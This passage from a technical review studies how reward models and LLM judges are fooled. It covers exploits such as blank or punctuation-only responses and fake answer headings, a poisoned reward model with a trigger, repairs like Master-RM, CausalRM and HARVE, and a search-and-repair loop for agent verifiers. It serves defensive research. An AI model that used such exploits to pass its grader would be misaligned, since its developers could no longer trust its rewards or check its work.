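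Pathmanathan and Huang then tested the patched model on padding, repetition, capital letters and misspelled harmful words. On average it became more robust to these edits, but slightly less robust to capital letters, so the four edits probably don't all depend on the same weakness. Accuracy on ordinary pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. Each dataset has 512 test pairs, so the drops are only three and nine pairs and could easily be chance. Pathmanathan and Huang stress that their method finds failures but not the reasons for them.

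### Master-RM

Zhao and colleagues found an easy way to produce wrong examples. They took 20,000 questions from the 160,000 graded examples described earlier, had GPT-4o-mini write a step-by-step answer to each, and kept only the first sentence. They labelled these sentences wrong because the first sentence usually restates the task and contains no result. They then added them to the original 160,000 examples and trained reward models, called Master-RMs, on the combined data. They made sure that this data contained none of the ten patterns they used to test the models.

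The table compares three versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model. The wider set is the collection of exploits that Li and colleagues later gathered from six other models. A problem counts as a false positive in this set if any of the exploits works on it, so the rate for a typical single exploit is much lower. VerifyBench-Hard tests ordinary grading.

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Ten patterns, average | Ten patterns, worst case | Wider set | VerifyBench-Hard accuracy |
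|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 12.6% | 31.0% | Not comparable | 80.2% |
| Trained on 160,000 graded responses | 1.1% | 11.5% | 6.2% | 82.5% |
| Master-RM, with 20,000 first sentences added | 0.1% | 2.9% | 5.8% | 84.4% |

Most of the improvement already appears in the middle row, which is the control. Training on ordinary graded responses cut the average false-positive rate from 12.6% to 1.1% before Zhao and colleagues added any examples aimed at exploits.

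The added sentences still had an effect that extended beyond stock openings. On a set of general reasoning questions, the control accepted a blank space 11.5% of the time and a single punctuation mark 11.0% of the time. Master-RM accepted them 0.1% and 2.9% of the time, although its added examples were all full sentences. It agreed with human graders about as often as the control did, so it had not simply become stricter. By the test described earlier, this is evidence that openings and near-empty responses exploit the same weakness in this judge. Failure to check for a final answer is a good candidate for that weakness, because the added first sentences usually lack one, and a judge that learned to require one would also reject blanks.

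On the wider set, the added sentences made almost no difference. Either most of the remaining exploits use another weakness, or some of the acceptances are correct. Both judges had the same acceptance rate, 2.25%, on the AIME problems, whose answers are whole numbers. This would happen if a few strings contained the right number by chance. In some of their other tests, Li and colleagues excluded strings containing the reference answer.

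### Three judges and nine classes

Li and colleagues ran the most thorough test of patching. They trained each judge only on exploits found with models from its own family, then tested it on exploits from other families. For example, they trained Omni-Judge, which is based on Llama, on 265 exploits from Llama models and tested it on 572 from Qwen and Gemma models. As before, a problem counts as a false positive if any test exploit works on it.

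They compared two ways of drawing training examples from the same exploits. Plain training draws uniformly at random from all the exploits. Class-balanced training first chooses one of the nine surface classes described earlier uniformly at random, then chooses an exploit from that class in the same way.

| Judge | Unpatched | Plain training | Class-balanced training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 98.3% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
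| Qwen2.5-RLVR | 1.5% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Omni-Judge | 30.4% | 32.3% | 10.0% |

(Qwen2.5-RLVR is the judge trained on 160,000 graded responses.) All the patched judges in the table still accepted at least 99.9% of correct answers.

For Qwen3-30B, plain training on exploits from Qwen models stopped nearly all the exploits from Llama and Gemma models. This is consistent with a single broad weakness, such as accepting responses that have no final answer. But the test was easier than one on new classes of exploit, because Li and colleagues split the exploits by the model that produced them, so the same class can appear in both the training and test sets.

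Omni-Judge's average hides large changes in opposite directions. The last row of the next table shows what happened when Li and colleagues trained it on the ten patterns that Zhao and colleagues had used for testing. (They call this the Master-RM recipe, but the real Master-RM never trained on those patterns.)

| Training of Omni-Judge | AIME | MATH | Grade-school problems | Multi-subject questions | Average |
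|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 23.3% | 62.3% | 34.0% | 30.4% |
| Plain | 2.3% | 14.7% | 40.3% | 71.7% | 32.3% |
| Class-balanced | 2.0% | 14.0% | 7.0% | 17.0% | 10.0% |
| Ten hand-picked patterns | 1.7% | 10.3% | 12.0% | 36.0% | 15.0% |

Plain training helped on two sets but doubled the false-positive rate on multi-subject questions. On those questions, 99% of the successful exploits belonged to one class, those that imitate the heading above a reference answer. Only two of the 265 training exploits belong to that class, so plain training would have drawn about 13 of the 1,666 exploit-only training examples from it, compared with 185 when every class was equally likely.

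Li and colleagues also varied how many exploits Omni-Judge trained on and how they chose them.

| Exploits used for training | False-positive rate on exploits from other families |
|---|---|
| 5, from five classes | 1.3% |
| 10, from nine classes | 4.0% |
| 10 strongest | 98.2% |
| 20, spread over classes | 12.5% |
| 50, spread over classes | 99.9% |
| 265, balanced by problems flipped | 96.8% |
| 265, balanced by similarity of text | 99.6% |

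The judge trained on five exploits had a low false-positive rate, but it also rejected one correct answer in six. The judges trained on 10, 20 or 50 exploits accepted every correct answer in the test.

Li and colleagues conclude that the variety of mechanisms in a patch set matters more than the number or strength of the exploits. The main evidence is the contrast between 4.0% and 98.2%, with ten exploits in both cases. They also tested the patched judges on 3,954 new exploits from a second search, where Omni-Judge's rate was 31.0% after plain training and 12.3% after class-balanced training. This confirms that the class-balanced judge is the more robust of the two, but it doesn't show that the same training method would produce a robust judge again.

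### Whether variety explains the results

The nine classes describe the text of an exploit, and nearly half of the 265 exploits are in a catch-all class for ordinary short text. Li and colleagues say the ten hand-picked patterns cover six of the nine classes, but by their published sorting rule, all ten seem to belong to the catch-all class because none contains a special marker. If so, training on ten exploits from a single class cut Omni-Judge's average rate from 30.4% to 15.0%, and did better than training on the class-balanced set on AIME and MATH. The variety in the patterns' wording and language may still have helped, even if they all belong to one class.

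The results for the ten strongest exploits are also hard to explain by a lack of classes. Li and colleagues say they tested every patched judge on all 265 exploits from its own family, regardless of which ones it had trained on. After training on the ten strongest, Omni-Judge's rate on the 265 fell from 99.1% to 1.3%, so those ten were enough to stop all nine classes as Llama models produce them. The patch failed on exploits from Qwen and Gemma models, so those exploits must differ from the Llama ones in some way that the classes don't fully capture.

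Much of the advantage of class-balanced training could come from one class. Multi-subject questions, where the imitation headings caused most of the errors, account for 61% of the improvement over plain training. A developer could test this by adding more of these questions to the plain training set and changing nothing else. If the false-positive rate fell to about 10%, the improvement would be due to having enough examples of one weakness rather than to general variety.

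The failures of the two automatic groupings are also inconclusive. Grouping exploits by the problems they flip produced one group of 248 and eight groups with a single exploit each. Because each group got equal exposure, the eight exploits in their own groups supplied about 89% of the examples that consisted of an exploit alone. This was close to training on eight unusual exploits, so the result is weak evidence about whether grouping by effect could work with a better method.

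Grouping exploits by similarity of text produced 11 groups of 9 to 59 exploits each. Li and colleagues argue that this grouping failed because it scattered exploits with the same mechanism over several groups. But it only made each exploit between 0.4 and about 2.7 times as frequent as in plain training. Such a modest change would be a surprising cause of the rise in the false-positive rate from 32.3% to 99.6%, so the training process may instead be unstable.

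The spread of the results supports the same conclusion. Li and colleagues trained ten versions of Omni-Judge, including on the hand-picked patterns. Six had false-positive rates of 32.3% or less, and the other four had rates of 96.8% or more. Each configuration in the sweep was trained with only one seed, which fixes the random choices made during training. Li and colleagues say that the results on separate problem sets limit how much the seed could matter, but all four sets test the same trained judge, so they can't show how a second run would turn out. If four runs in ten failed by chance, whatever the training set, there would be a 24% chance that the class-spread ten would succeed and the strongest ten would fail. Training with ten seeds at each of the four sizes in the sweep would take about 16 hours on one processor and would largely settle the question.

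### The collapse at fifty exploits

The four bad versions of Omni-Judge had false-positive rates over three times that of the unpatched judge, so their training had failed to generalise and had also made them accept exploits that they used to reject.

Li and colleagues attribute the collapse at fifty exploits to the make-up of the set, in which two classes supplied 41 of the 50 (82%). But the two largest classes supply even more of the full set, 230 of 265 (87%), and plain training on that set gave 32.3%, so too much weight on two classes can't be the whole explanation. The set of fifty could also have been more balanced. Drawing as evenly across classes as the available exploits allowed would have taken only about 21 from the two largest.

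When they repeated the sweep on Qwen2.5-RLVR, the rate stayed between 0.5% and 1.0% at every size. They take this as support for their explanation because that judge was trained on a more balanced set. But the judge also has a different base model and accepted only 1.5% before patching, so it may never have been at risk.

The ordinary examples may also have caused the damage, though nobody has tested this. The correct examples match the reference answer, and the incorrect ones either state a different answer or contain a known exploit. A judge could fit all these labels by rejecting known exploits and conflicting answers and accepting everything else. It would then accept an unfamiliar exploit that states no answer. If so, patching would have strengthened the suspected shared feature (the absence of a conflict with the reference) and added the known exploits as exceptions.

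Li and colleagues tested a fine-tuned Omni-Judge on ordinary wrong answers and found that it accepted only 9 of 11,400 on MATH, so it doesn't accept everything that lacks an exploit. It could still be following the rule above, because ordinary wrong answers conflict with the reference. The control in step 4 of the procedure would be a better test. If training on the ordinary examples alone also raised the false-positive rate to nearly 100%, the choice of exploits would not be the cause. The developer could then add wrong examples that state no answer, such as the first sentences that Zhao and colleagues used.

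### Choosing exploits by weakness

A patch set should contain examples of each weakness, but a developer usually knows only what the exploits look like. Training on one class of exploit and testing on another, as described earlier, can show which classes share a weakness. The developer patches one copy of the verifier for each class and tests each copy on every class. The numbers in this table are invented.

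| Training data | Blank responses | Punctuation | Imitation headings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary responses only | 60% | 55% | 50% |
| With blank responses added | 1% | 8% | 48% |
| With punctuation added | 6% | 1% | 51% |
| With imitation headings added | 57% | 54% | 2% |

Training a verifier on blank responses also protects it against punctuation, and vice versa, so these two classes of exploit probably rely on the same weakness. Imitation headings seem to rely on a different one. If the developer can train on only 200 examples, 100 blank responses and 100 imitation headings would be a better choice than 100 blank responses and 100 punctuation marks, because the first set probably covers both weaknesses.

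Training on one class of exploit will sometimes protect against another, but not the reverse. If training on stock openings protects against blanks but training on blanks doesn't protect against openings, both classes may still exploit the same weakness, because the verifier trained on blanks may have learned only a narrow exception for them. In that case, the developer should train on the openings.

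For nine classes, this test needs nine patched copies and a control. With five seeds each, that makes 50 training runs, which take about 20 hours on one processor for a judge the size of Omni-Judge. As before, the comparison is informative only if each copy still accepts correct answers.

Developers who use an automated search to collect exploits face the same choice when they pick a diversity measure, which the search often needs so that it doesn't keep returning versions of the same exploit. A measure based on wording can reward the search for finding many rewordings of an exploit that all use one weakness. Counting surface classes has the same problem, and it also misses differences within a catch-all class.

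A better measure would count a new exploit as different only if it fools both the unpatched verifier and one patched against the exploits found so far. If it didn't have to fool the unpatched verifier, a patch like the one with fifty exploits would make almost every string look like a new weakness, even though the patch had caused those failures. The patch should include several forms of each exploit, because otherwise the verifier might learn to reject only one form, and the others would look new.

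Retraining after every discovery would be too slow for a large judge such as Qwen3-30B, which took 8.3 hours to patch. To group exploits between rounds, the developer could compare how they shift the hidden state, after projecting out the readout direction, or which medium-difficulty problems they flip the verdict on. Neither measure is reliable on its own, so the developer should first check, on a few classes, that the measure gives the same groups as patching.

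## Removing a feature from a verifier

Patching a verifier against known exploits protects it only against those exploits and any others it generalises to. Removing the feature that these exploits rely on could also block exploits that nobody has found yet. A developer can try to remove the feature by changing the training data, the training objective or the trained model.

### Rewriting the training data

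A developer could try to build a training set in which brittle features no longer predict the label, as Ilyas and colleagues did for images. They started with a robust classifier, trained on adversarially altered images, and took the numbers in its last internal layer as the features it relies on. For each training image, they picked an unrelated second image and adjusted its pixels until the classifier produced nearly the same numbers for both. They gave the adjusted image the first image's label. The robust classifier's features should still predict that label, while anything left over from the second image should match the label only by chance.

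An ordinary network trained on these images was accurate on unaltered test images and resisted some adversarial ones, even though its training included no adversarial examples. When Ilyas and colleagues built a dataset the same way from a standard classifier, a network trained on it was accurate but had almost no robustness. They concluded that brittleness comes partly from the data, not only from the training method.

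Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 and measured accuracy under alterations of different sizes, again in steps on the 255-step brightness scale.

| Training set and method | Unaltered images | Up to 3 steps | Up to 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images, standard training | 94.1% | 3.7% | 0.7% |
| Original images, adversarial training | 87.8% | 83.2% | 61.6% |
| Set built from a robust classifier, standard training | 84.5% | 42.2% | 2.0% |
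| Set built from a standard classifier, standard training | 81.5% | 3.4% | 2.0% |

The robust set protects against small alterations, but at eight steps it does no better than the set built from a standard classifier. Accuracy at that size is 2.0%, compared with 61.6% with adversarial training.

The remaining weakness could have been due to bugs, which no change to the features would fix. Crawford and colleagues checked this with their transfer score. At eight steps, only 1.6% of the successful alterations scored below 0.01 and 9.6% below 0.10, so most of them changed patterns that other networks trained in the same way had also learned. Non-robust features were therefore still available in the supposedly robust set. Crawford and colleagues favour the explanation that a robust feature can be built from many non-robust ones. An image containing the robust feature would then also contain its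 non-robust parts, which ordinary training can use directly.

The same thing could easily happen with text. Suppose a developer rewrites responses so that only the completeness of the argument predicts the label. Complete arguments tend to have connecting words, a stated result and a certain length, and a verifier could learn any of these instead. The image method also needs a robust model, and a developer who already had a robust verifier could just use it. Making a known cue equally common in correct and wrong answers, as in the invented example earlier, doesn't require a robust model. But someone has to identify the cue first, and the verifier can still learn other properties that correlate with it.

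### Changing the training objective

Adversarial training is the most direct way to penalise brittle features. In the notation used earlier, with L for the loss on one example, it minimises

E[ max over δ in Δ(x) of L(x + δ, y) ].

Relying on a feature raises this loss if an allowed change can make the feature indicate the wrong label, so training pushes the model away from using it. To train a verifier this way, the developer would have to specify the allowed edits and, at every training step, search for one that raises the loss. The verifier would remain unprotected against edits outside the specified set.

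Other methods penalise dependence on a particular attribute, such as length, but the developer has to know which attribute to control. CausalRM, the reward model that Yang and colleagues designed, is meant to work without that knowledge. It maps the hidden state h to two vectors, z_c for the "causal" factors and z_n for everything else, and computes the score from z_c alone. The model minimises

L_pref + λ₁K_c + λ₂L_rec + λ₃K_n − λ₄L_adv,

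where the λs are weights that the developer chooses. The terms are:

- L_pref, the usual preference loss for the score
- K_c and K_n, penalties that limit how much information each vector carries about h
- L_rec, the error in reconstructing h from the two vectors together
- L_adv, the loss of a second head that tries to predict the preferred response from z_n

The second head learns to predict preferences from z_n as well as it can. The rest of the model trains on the opposite objective, so that z_n becomes useless for predicting preferences.

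This objective may not remove shortcuts. Suppose people in the training data usually prefer longer responses. The second head can use any information about length in z_n, so training pushes that information out. The reconstruction still needs it, so it has to go into z_c, where it also helps reduce the preference loss. Only K_c discourages this, and it penalises useful and spurious information alike. More generally, the preference loss doesn't distinguish spurious cues from real signs of quality. Separating them requires further information, such as how people judge a response after an edit.

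Nevertheless, CausalRM did well in a test with a planted shortcut. Yang and colleagues added a stock agreeable opening to 80% of the preferred responses in a dialogue training set and 20% of the rejected ones. In the test set, they added it to 30% of each kind, so it no longer indicated the better response. The table shows how much accuracy each reward model lost compared with a version trained on clean data. It also gives results from a separate experiment in which they trained policies on mathematics problems, starting from an accuracy of 66.9%.

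| Reward model | Accuracy lost to the planted opening | Policy's accuracy in mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 11.4 points | 67.8% |
| GoalRM, which adds a contrastive objective | 8.9 points | 72.5% |
| InfoRM, which limits information but doesn't split it | 4.0 points | 48.0% |
| CausalRM | 1.7 points | 74.0% |

If the opening was added to each test response independently, exactly one response had it in 42% of pairs. A model that always chose the response with the opening in those pairs, and was otherwise as accurate as before, would lose about 9 points. The standard model lost more than that, so it seems to have relied on the opening almost completely. InfoRM avoided most of the loss with only a limit on information, which suggests that this limit also accounts for much of CausalRM's robustness. The test is mild, because the opening favours the better response as often as the worse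 one, whereas an attacker would add it only to bad responses.

CausalRM's scores also varied little with length. When Yang and colleagues grouped preferred mathematics solutions by length, the groups' average scores had a standard deviation of only 0.03, while the other models clearly scored shorter solutions higher.

### Editing the reward head

A developer can also edit a reward model after training. A typical reward model computes its score as w · h, where h is the final hidden state and w, the reward head, is a vector of weights. HARVE, the method that Liu and colleagues proposed in June 2026 along with the RewardHackBench test set, changes only w:

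1. For each of the three or four patterns of bad answer on which the model does worst, take the average hidden-state shift described earlier, from the good answer to the bad one over the training pairs that fooled the model. Scale it to length 1, which gives a direction v for the pattern.
2. Find the subspace that the directions span, and the part of w that lies in it. If P is the projection onto the subspace, this part is Pw.
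3. Replace w with w − αPw, where α is the strength of the edit.

In a two-dimensional example, the head is (3, 4) and the only exploit direction is (1, 0). An answer that moves one unit along this direction gains 3 points. At strength 1, the head becomes (0, 4), and the movement no longer affects the score. At strength 1.25, the head becomes (−0.75, 4), and the same movement lowers the score by 0.75 points.

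Liu and colleagues chose the strength α separately for each model, and all eight values were above 1, so the edited models penalise the exploit directions instead of ignoring them. The algebra suggests why this worked best. Because v lies in the subspace, the new head gives it a score of (1 − α)(w · v). At α = 1 this score is zero, so in the pairs that fooled the model, the good and bad answers tie on average. The good answers score higher on average only if α is greater than 1. At α = 2.5, the value used for RM-Mistral, the model penalises each direction 1.5 times as strongly as it used to reward it.

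Under the definition used here, only an edit at strength 1 removes a feature, because a stronger edit makes the score depend on the feature with the opposite sign. A policy could exploit this too. For example, if the edit makes a reward model penalise answers without caveats, which it used to favour, a policy might earn reward by adding unnecessary caveats. Liu and colleagues did not train policies against the edited models, so it is not known whether this would happen.

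The next table gives the share of pairs in which each model scored the good answer higher. As a baseline, Liu and colleagues patched each model by fine-tuning it on the same 157 training pairs, mixed with three or five times as many general comparisons. The table shows the better of the two versions. RM-Bench separately tests sensitivity to subtle errors and style, and they used only its hard part.

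| Reward model | Strength | Targeted patterns, before → after | Targeted patterns, patched | Other patterns, before → after | RM-Bench, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3 (0.6B) | 1.25 | 53.2 → 85.5% | 58.4% | 73.1 → 77.5% | 56.9 → 62.0% |
| InternLM2 (1.8B) | 1.10 | 58.9 → 78.9% | 62.5% | 74.2 → 75.4% | 59.6 → 59.5% |
| GRM-Llama-3.2 (3B) | 1.25 | 46.5 → 82.9% | 54.3% | 84.8 → 84.4% | 53.0 → 56.6% |
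| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.2 (3B) | 1.25 | 75.1 → 92.4% | 76.9% | 85.5 → 86.5% | 69.4 → 70.9% |
| RM-Mistral (7B) | 2.50 | 67.9 → 90.3% | 84.5% | 72.3 → 76.5% | 44.4 → 65.1% |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 (8B) | 1.75 | 57.5 → 87.0% | 71.5% | 75.7 → 76.6% | 50.5 → 54.4% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1 (8B) | 1.10 | 65.9 → 84.4% | 73.6% | 91.2 → 89.6% | 54.7 → 61.2% |
| InternLM2 (20B) | 1.60 | 73.2 → 88.4% | 75.4% | 82.8 → 80.9% | 62.7 → 63.8% |

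According to these results, the edit raised accuracy on the targeted patterns by 24.0 points on average, beat the better patched version by 16.6 points and raised the RM-Bench score by 5.3 points. The paper's text gives smaller averages of 21.1, 13.7 and 2.4 points, without explaining the difference. The text also says that accuracy on the other patterns rose for all eight models, but in the results it fell for three.

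Some scores fell substantially even though the average rose. GRM-Llama-3.2's score on the mathematics part of RM-Bench fell from 36.2% to 28.9%, although its scores for chat and code rose by 33 and 21 points. Skywork-V2-Qwen3's code score fell from 44.2% to 37.1%. RM-Mistral accounts for about half of the total gain on RM-Bench, and without it the average gain is 3.1 points. Liu and colleagues considered RM-Bench results when choosing the strengths, so these scores are not a fully independent check.

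The comparison with patching may also be biased towards the edit. Fine-tuning used a single learning rate, kept the reward head fixed and ran for fewer than 200 steps, whereas the edit's strength was tuned for each model. Patching RM-Mistral came within 6 points of the edit on the targeted patterns, so a better-tuned patch might do well on other models. The edit's clearest advantage is that it needs few examples. Each direction came from about nine misranked pairs on average, and some came from only three.

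These results also bear on the common-root hypothesis. If one feature caused all 13 patterns, an edit based on three or four of them should also reduce errors on the rest. On average, the edit eliminated about 63% of the errors on the targeted patterns but only about 5% of those on the others. That is evidence against a single shared feature, although some of the other patterns rarely fooled the models before the edit, so there were few errors to remove. Three models show signs of a shared weakness. Edits based only on legal and policy answers raised their accuracy on pairs where the bad answer addresses a different question, by 17 points for Skywork-V2-Qwen3, 18 for RM-Mistral and 9 for FsfairX-LLaMA3.

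### Suppressing and correcting unstable features

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* tries two repairs that use its sparse autoencoders. Both leave the reward model's own weights unchanged.

The first method is feature steering. For each kind of edit, the study finds the 200 dictionary features whose average activation rises most when the edit is present. When the reward model scores a response, the method rebuilds the hidden state at layer 12 from the dictionary with these features set very close to zero. The later layers then compute the score from the rebuilt state.

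The second is residual correction, which keeps the original score and adds a learned weighted sum of all the normalised dictionary features. Training pushes this correction to restore the right ranking in edited pairs and to stay near zero in unedited ones. This is closer to a patch than to removal, because the original score still depends on the unstable features and the correction is meant to cancel their effect on the kinds of edit used in training.

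The table gives results on the dialogues about harmless behaviour. The study selected pairs so that, before the repair, each model ranked every unedited pair correctly and every edited pair wrongly. The first two rows give the range over four models, and the last row covers only the poisoned model.

| Edit | Steering: edited pairs right | Steering: unedited pairs right | Correction: edited pairs right | Correction: unedited pairs right |
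|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases | 25.5–44.0% | 76.8–92.3% | 20.5–65.3% | 85.2–98.1% |
| Appended phrases | 25.2–60.5% | 74.8–91.4% | 81.3–100% | 86.8–96.1% |
| Planted trigger | 95.1% | 95.6% | 21.3% | 97.7% |

Steering works best on the trigger. In the earlier comparison with random features, the results were 95.1% against 14.1% for the trigger, but only 35.4% against 34.8% for paraphrases in the same model, so the method has not found the cause for paraphrases.

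Like a patch, the correction depends on the edits used to train it. For one reward model, it restored 81.3% of the rankings reversed by appended phrases, and 68.7% when the phrases had new wording. That is still useful generalisation, because the new phrases shared no distinctive vocabulary with the old ones.

Steering can greatly reduce performance on other tasks. On RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, steering cut the score of Skywork-Qwen3-4B from 83.0% to between 57.9% and 59.8%. In one configuration, the model's mathematics score fell from 73.2% to 37.2%, while its safety score rose slightly. The correction kept the overall score between 82.6% and 84.3%.

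Much of this loss in accuracy may come from rebuilding the hidden state rather than from suppressing the features. The loss was about the same whichever kind of edit the features came from, and in the poisoned model, suppressing random features reduced accuracy on unedited pairs about as much as suppressing the chosen ones. The autoencoders were trained only on dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness, so they may reconstruct mathematical text badly. A developer could test this by rebuilding the hidden state without suppressing any features. If most of the loss remained, steering with an autoencoder trained on more varied text might reduce accuracy much less.

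### The cost of losing a useful feature

One objection to removing a feature is that it can lower accuracy on ordinary data. Tsipras and colleagues constructed a task in which this loss is unavoidable. The loss also occurs in practice. In the replication by Crawford and colleagues, adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 94.1% to 87.8%.

However, CausalRM was more accurate on average than the standard reward model. It scored 70.1% against 67.9% on mathematics comparisons like those in its training data, and 85.6% against 83.0% on other mathematics sets. Presumably the standard model was not making full use of its better evidence. CausalRM did worse on the competition problems in MATH, where it scored 58.4% and the standard model scored 60.2%.

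The other repairs' effect on ordinary accuracy is harder to judge. The model had ranked all the unedited pairs in the autoencoder study correctly before the repair, so changing the scores could lower accuracy on them but not raise it. These also seem to be the original versions of pairs whose ranking an edit reversed, and many of them probably already had close scores. A random sample of ordinary comparisons, including some that the model gets wrong, would give a fairer estimate.

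### Features that overlap with quality

A brittle feature may be hard to separate from a property that people value. For example, a wrong answer can sound confident, but a confident answer is also better than a hedged one when the facts are certain. A reward model may represent warranted and unwarranted confidence along the same direction, so an edit that penalises unwarranted confidence would also penalise the warranted kind.

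Liu and colleagues provide some evidence of this overlap. They estimated a style direction for each reward model by comparing its hidden states for long and short good answers. The exploit directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.40 with the style direction, so they partly reflect style or elaboration. Removing only the style direction from the smaller InternLM2 model lowered its accuracy by 15.4 points on the targeted patterns and 11.2 points on other professional patterns, so that model's style direction evidently also carried information about quality.

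They also report that removing the full exploit directions raised accuracy on the targeted patterns by 16.7 points on average. Removing only the style part changed it by −0.8 points, and removing only the rest raised it by 5.3. They take this as a sign that the parts interact. A simpler explanation is that a ranking changes only when the score gap changes sign. Suppose a bad answer gains 1.5 points from style and 1.5 from the rest of the exploit direction but loses 1 point for its flaw, so it leads a good answer by 2 points. Removing either gain leaves it ahead by 0.5, and removing both puts it behind by 1, even though the two gains add without interacting.

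Pairs that differ in only one flaw reduce the feature's overlap with legitimate content, because most of what the two answers share cancels when one hidden state is subtracted from the other. But matching can't separate two properties that the model represents in the same way. To check for this problem, a developer also needs pairs in which the good answer has the suspect feature, such as a justified confident answer beside a needlessly hedged one. If the edited model gets more of these wrong than before, the edit has removed some information about real quality. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* suggests that this overlap may also be why paraphrases were so hard to correct.

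### What a linear edit can leave behind

An edit based on an average direction can miss some of the ways an exploit changes the hidden state. With the head (3, 4) again, suppose half of the fooled pairs shift the hidden state by (2, 1) and half by (2, −1). The bad answers gain 10 points in the first half and 2 points in the second. The average shift is (2, 0), so the method again finds the direction (1, 0). After an edit at strength 1, the bad answers in the first half still gain 4 points. At strength 1.25 they still gain 2.5, so half of the exploits still work even though the average exploit does not.

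A cue can also change the hidden state without shifting its average. Suppose one component of the hidden state is 0 when the cue is absent and either 1 or −1, equally often, when it is present. The average is 0 in both cases, so subtracting one average from the other doesn't reveal the cue. A later layer could still recover it by in effect squaring the component.

How much this matters depends on where the developer makes the edit. HARVE makes it just before the model computes the score as a weighted sum, so no later layer can rebuild the removed direction, but the cue may still affect the score along other directions. Feature steering edits layer 12, and every later layer can combine the traces that are left. These traces could be one reason feature steering often failed to restore the ranking, although choosing the wrong features would have the same effect.

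A developer can check for remaining traces of the cue by training a small nonlinear classifier to detect it from the edited hidden state. Even if the classifier succeeds, that doesn't prove the verdict depends on the cue, since a model can represent information that doesn't affect its output. The editing test described earlier is therefore still needed.

### When one shortcut replaces another

Zhiheng Li and colleagues named this problem in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), which argues that image classifiers often have several shortcuts and that mitigating one can amplify others. Later work found similar effects with different causes. In Alavi's experiment with marked pictures of cats and dogs, the ignored marks had been offsetting the misleading ones. In Lamparth and colleagues' study, a length penalty did not change the reward model, and the policy moved towards confident language.

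Retraining can strengthen a shortcut in another way. Suppose long responses in the training data always have a confident tone, short ones never do, and the best fit gives the two cues a total weight of 2. Training that favours small weights gives each cue a weight of 1. An exploit that fakes only the tone, with 1.5 points of other evidence against it, scores −0.5 and fails. If the developer hides length from the model and retrains it, tone gets the full weight of 2, so the same exploit scores +0.5 and passes.

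Editing a finished reward head avoids this transfer of weight because nothing is retrained, but it can still remove evidence that had been offsetting another shortcut. After the edits by Liu and colleagues, four of the eight reward models did worse on pairs in which good style hides a flaw. The largest drops were 4.7 points, or nine of 193 pairs, so any effect is small.

InfoRM is a more worrying case. It lost only 4.0 points to the planted opening, but when Yang and colleagues trained a policy on mathematics against another InfoRM model, the policy ended far below its starting accuracy while the predicted reward stayed high. The two experiments used different data, so they are not direct evidence that one shortcut replaced another. They do show that a verifier's resistance to one known cue is a poor guide to how reliable it will be when a policy is trained against it.

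After one brittle feature is removed, a verifier may rely more on another. This risk is a reason to remove related features together and to retest the verifier on every known class of exploit, including those it resisted before the repair. It is also a reason to improve how well the verifier checks the reasoning itself, for example with more training pairs that differ only in whether the reasoning is correct. A stronger check can outweigh more of the remaining brittle features, so the developer has fewer to find and remove.

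## Testing a repaired verifier against renewed search

A repaired verifier can reject every exploit on a developer's list and still have the weakness that made them work. Suppose relying on one brittle feature makes a verifier accept 1,000 forms of incorrect response, and the list contains 100 of them. A patch that makes the verifier reject those 100 and 400 similar forms leaves 500 that still work, while removing the feature leaves none. Both repairs bring the false-positive rate on the list to zero. The list also becomes less informative each time the developer uses it to choose between repairs, because the chosen repair may only happen to suit the list.

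Four further checks give better evidence:

1. Try classes of exploit that the repair did not use.
2. Search for new exploits against the repaired verifier.
3. Measure accuracy on ordinary answers, including formats that the repair data did not contain.
4. Train a policy on the verifier's verdicts and grade its responses in some other way.

The fourth check takes the most computing time, so it makes sense to leave it until the verifier has passed the others.

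### New classes and new searches

Results for General-Verifier show why the first check should cover whole classes of exploits. Li and colleagues tested it with exploits that they had found with other models. In each of four sets, fewer than 4% of the problems had any exploit that worked, and none worked on MATH. They then tried ten responses from a different class, which imitate the layout of the grading prompt. For 32% of a sample of MATH problems, at least one of these responses worked.

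For the second check, Li and colleagues used the 3,954 new exploits they had found by repeating their search on two of the original models with a different random sample of problems. The table gives the share of problems on which at least one exploit worked.

| Patched judge | Exploits from the first search, other model families | New exploits from the second search |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, plain training | 0.4% | 10.3% |
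| Qwen2.5-RLVR, plain training | 0.5% | 8.8% |
| Omni-Judge, plain training | 32.3% | 31.0% |
| Omni-Judge, class-balanced training | 10.0% | 12.3% |

When tested on the first list of exploits, the two Qwen judges appeared almost completely repaired, but new exploits fooled them on about one problem in ten. The true difference may be smaller, because a longer list gives a judge more chances to be fooled on each problem and some of the acceptances may be correct. All four patched judges had similar rates on each mathematics set: 5–8% on AIME, 10–16% on MATH and 15–20% on grade-school problems. Judges with different weaknesses would be unlikely to agree so closely, so chance matches with the reference answer may explain part of these rates. A developer should remove such matches before counting.

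The second search did not target the patched judges, but Li and colleagues also searched against two of them directly and had no success in 50 attempts on Omni-Judge or 807 on Qwen3-30B. These results are compatible with true success rates of up to about 6% for Omni-Judge and 0.4% for Qwen3-30B. The Omni-Judge result is also weak because the same kind of search on the unpatched judge had found only 35 real exploits, each of which worked on a single problem. The exploits that most often fooled it came from other models, so a search based on its own outputs would have missed its main weakness even before the patch. A fresh search should therefore draw candidates from several models, including the policy the developer plans to train.

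### Repeated search and repair

A developer can also alternate between searching for exploits and repairing the verifier. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, did this for programs that grade language-model agents on computer tasks. These verifiers are written code, so their weaknesses are programming mistakes rather than brittle features. The procedure would be much the same for a learned verifier.

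Zeng and colleagues first isolated each verifier so that the agent could not tamper with it. A language model with access to the verifier's code then looked for a way to pass without doing the task, and a second model call proposed a repair. Each accepted repair became the target of the next attack, for up to 15 rounds. GPT-5.6-Luna did both the attacking and the repairing, and Zeng and colleagues then tested the repaired verifiers with stronger models. The table shows how often Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 102 tasks.

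| Rounds of repair | Cheating with published exploits as hints | Cheating with access to the verifier's code | Solving the task honestly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original verifiers | 95.4% | 99.3% | 93.1% |
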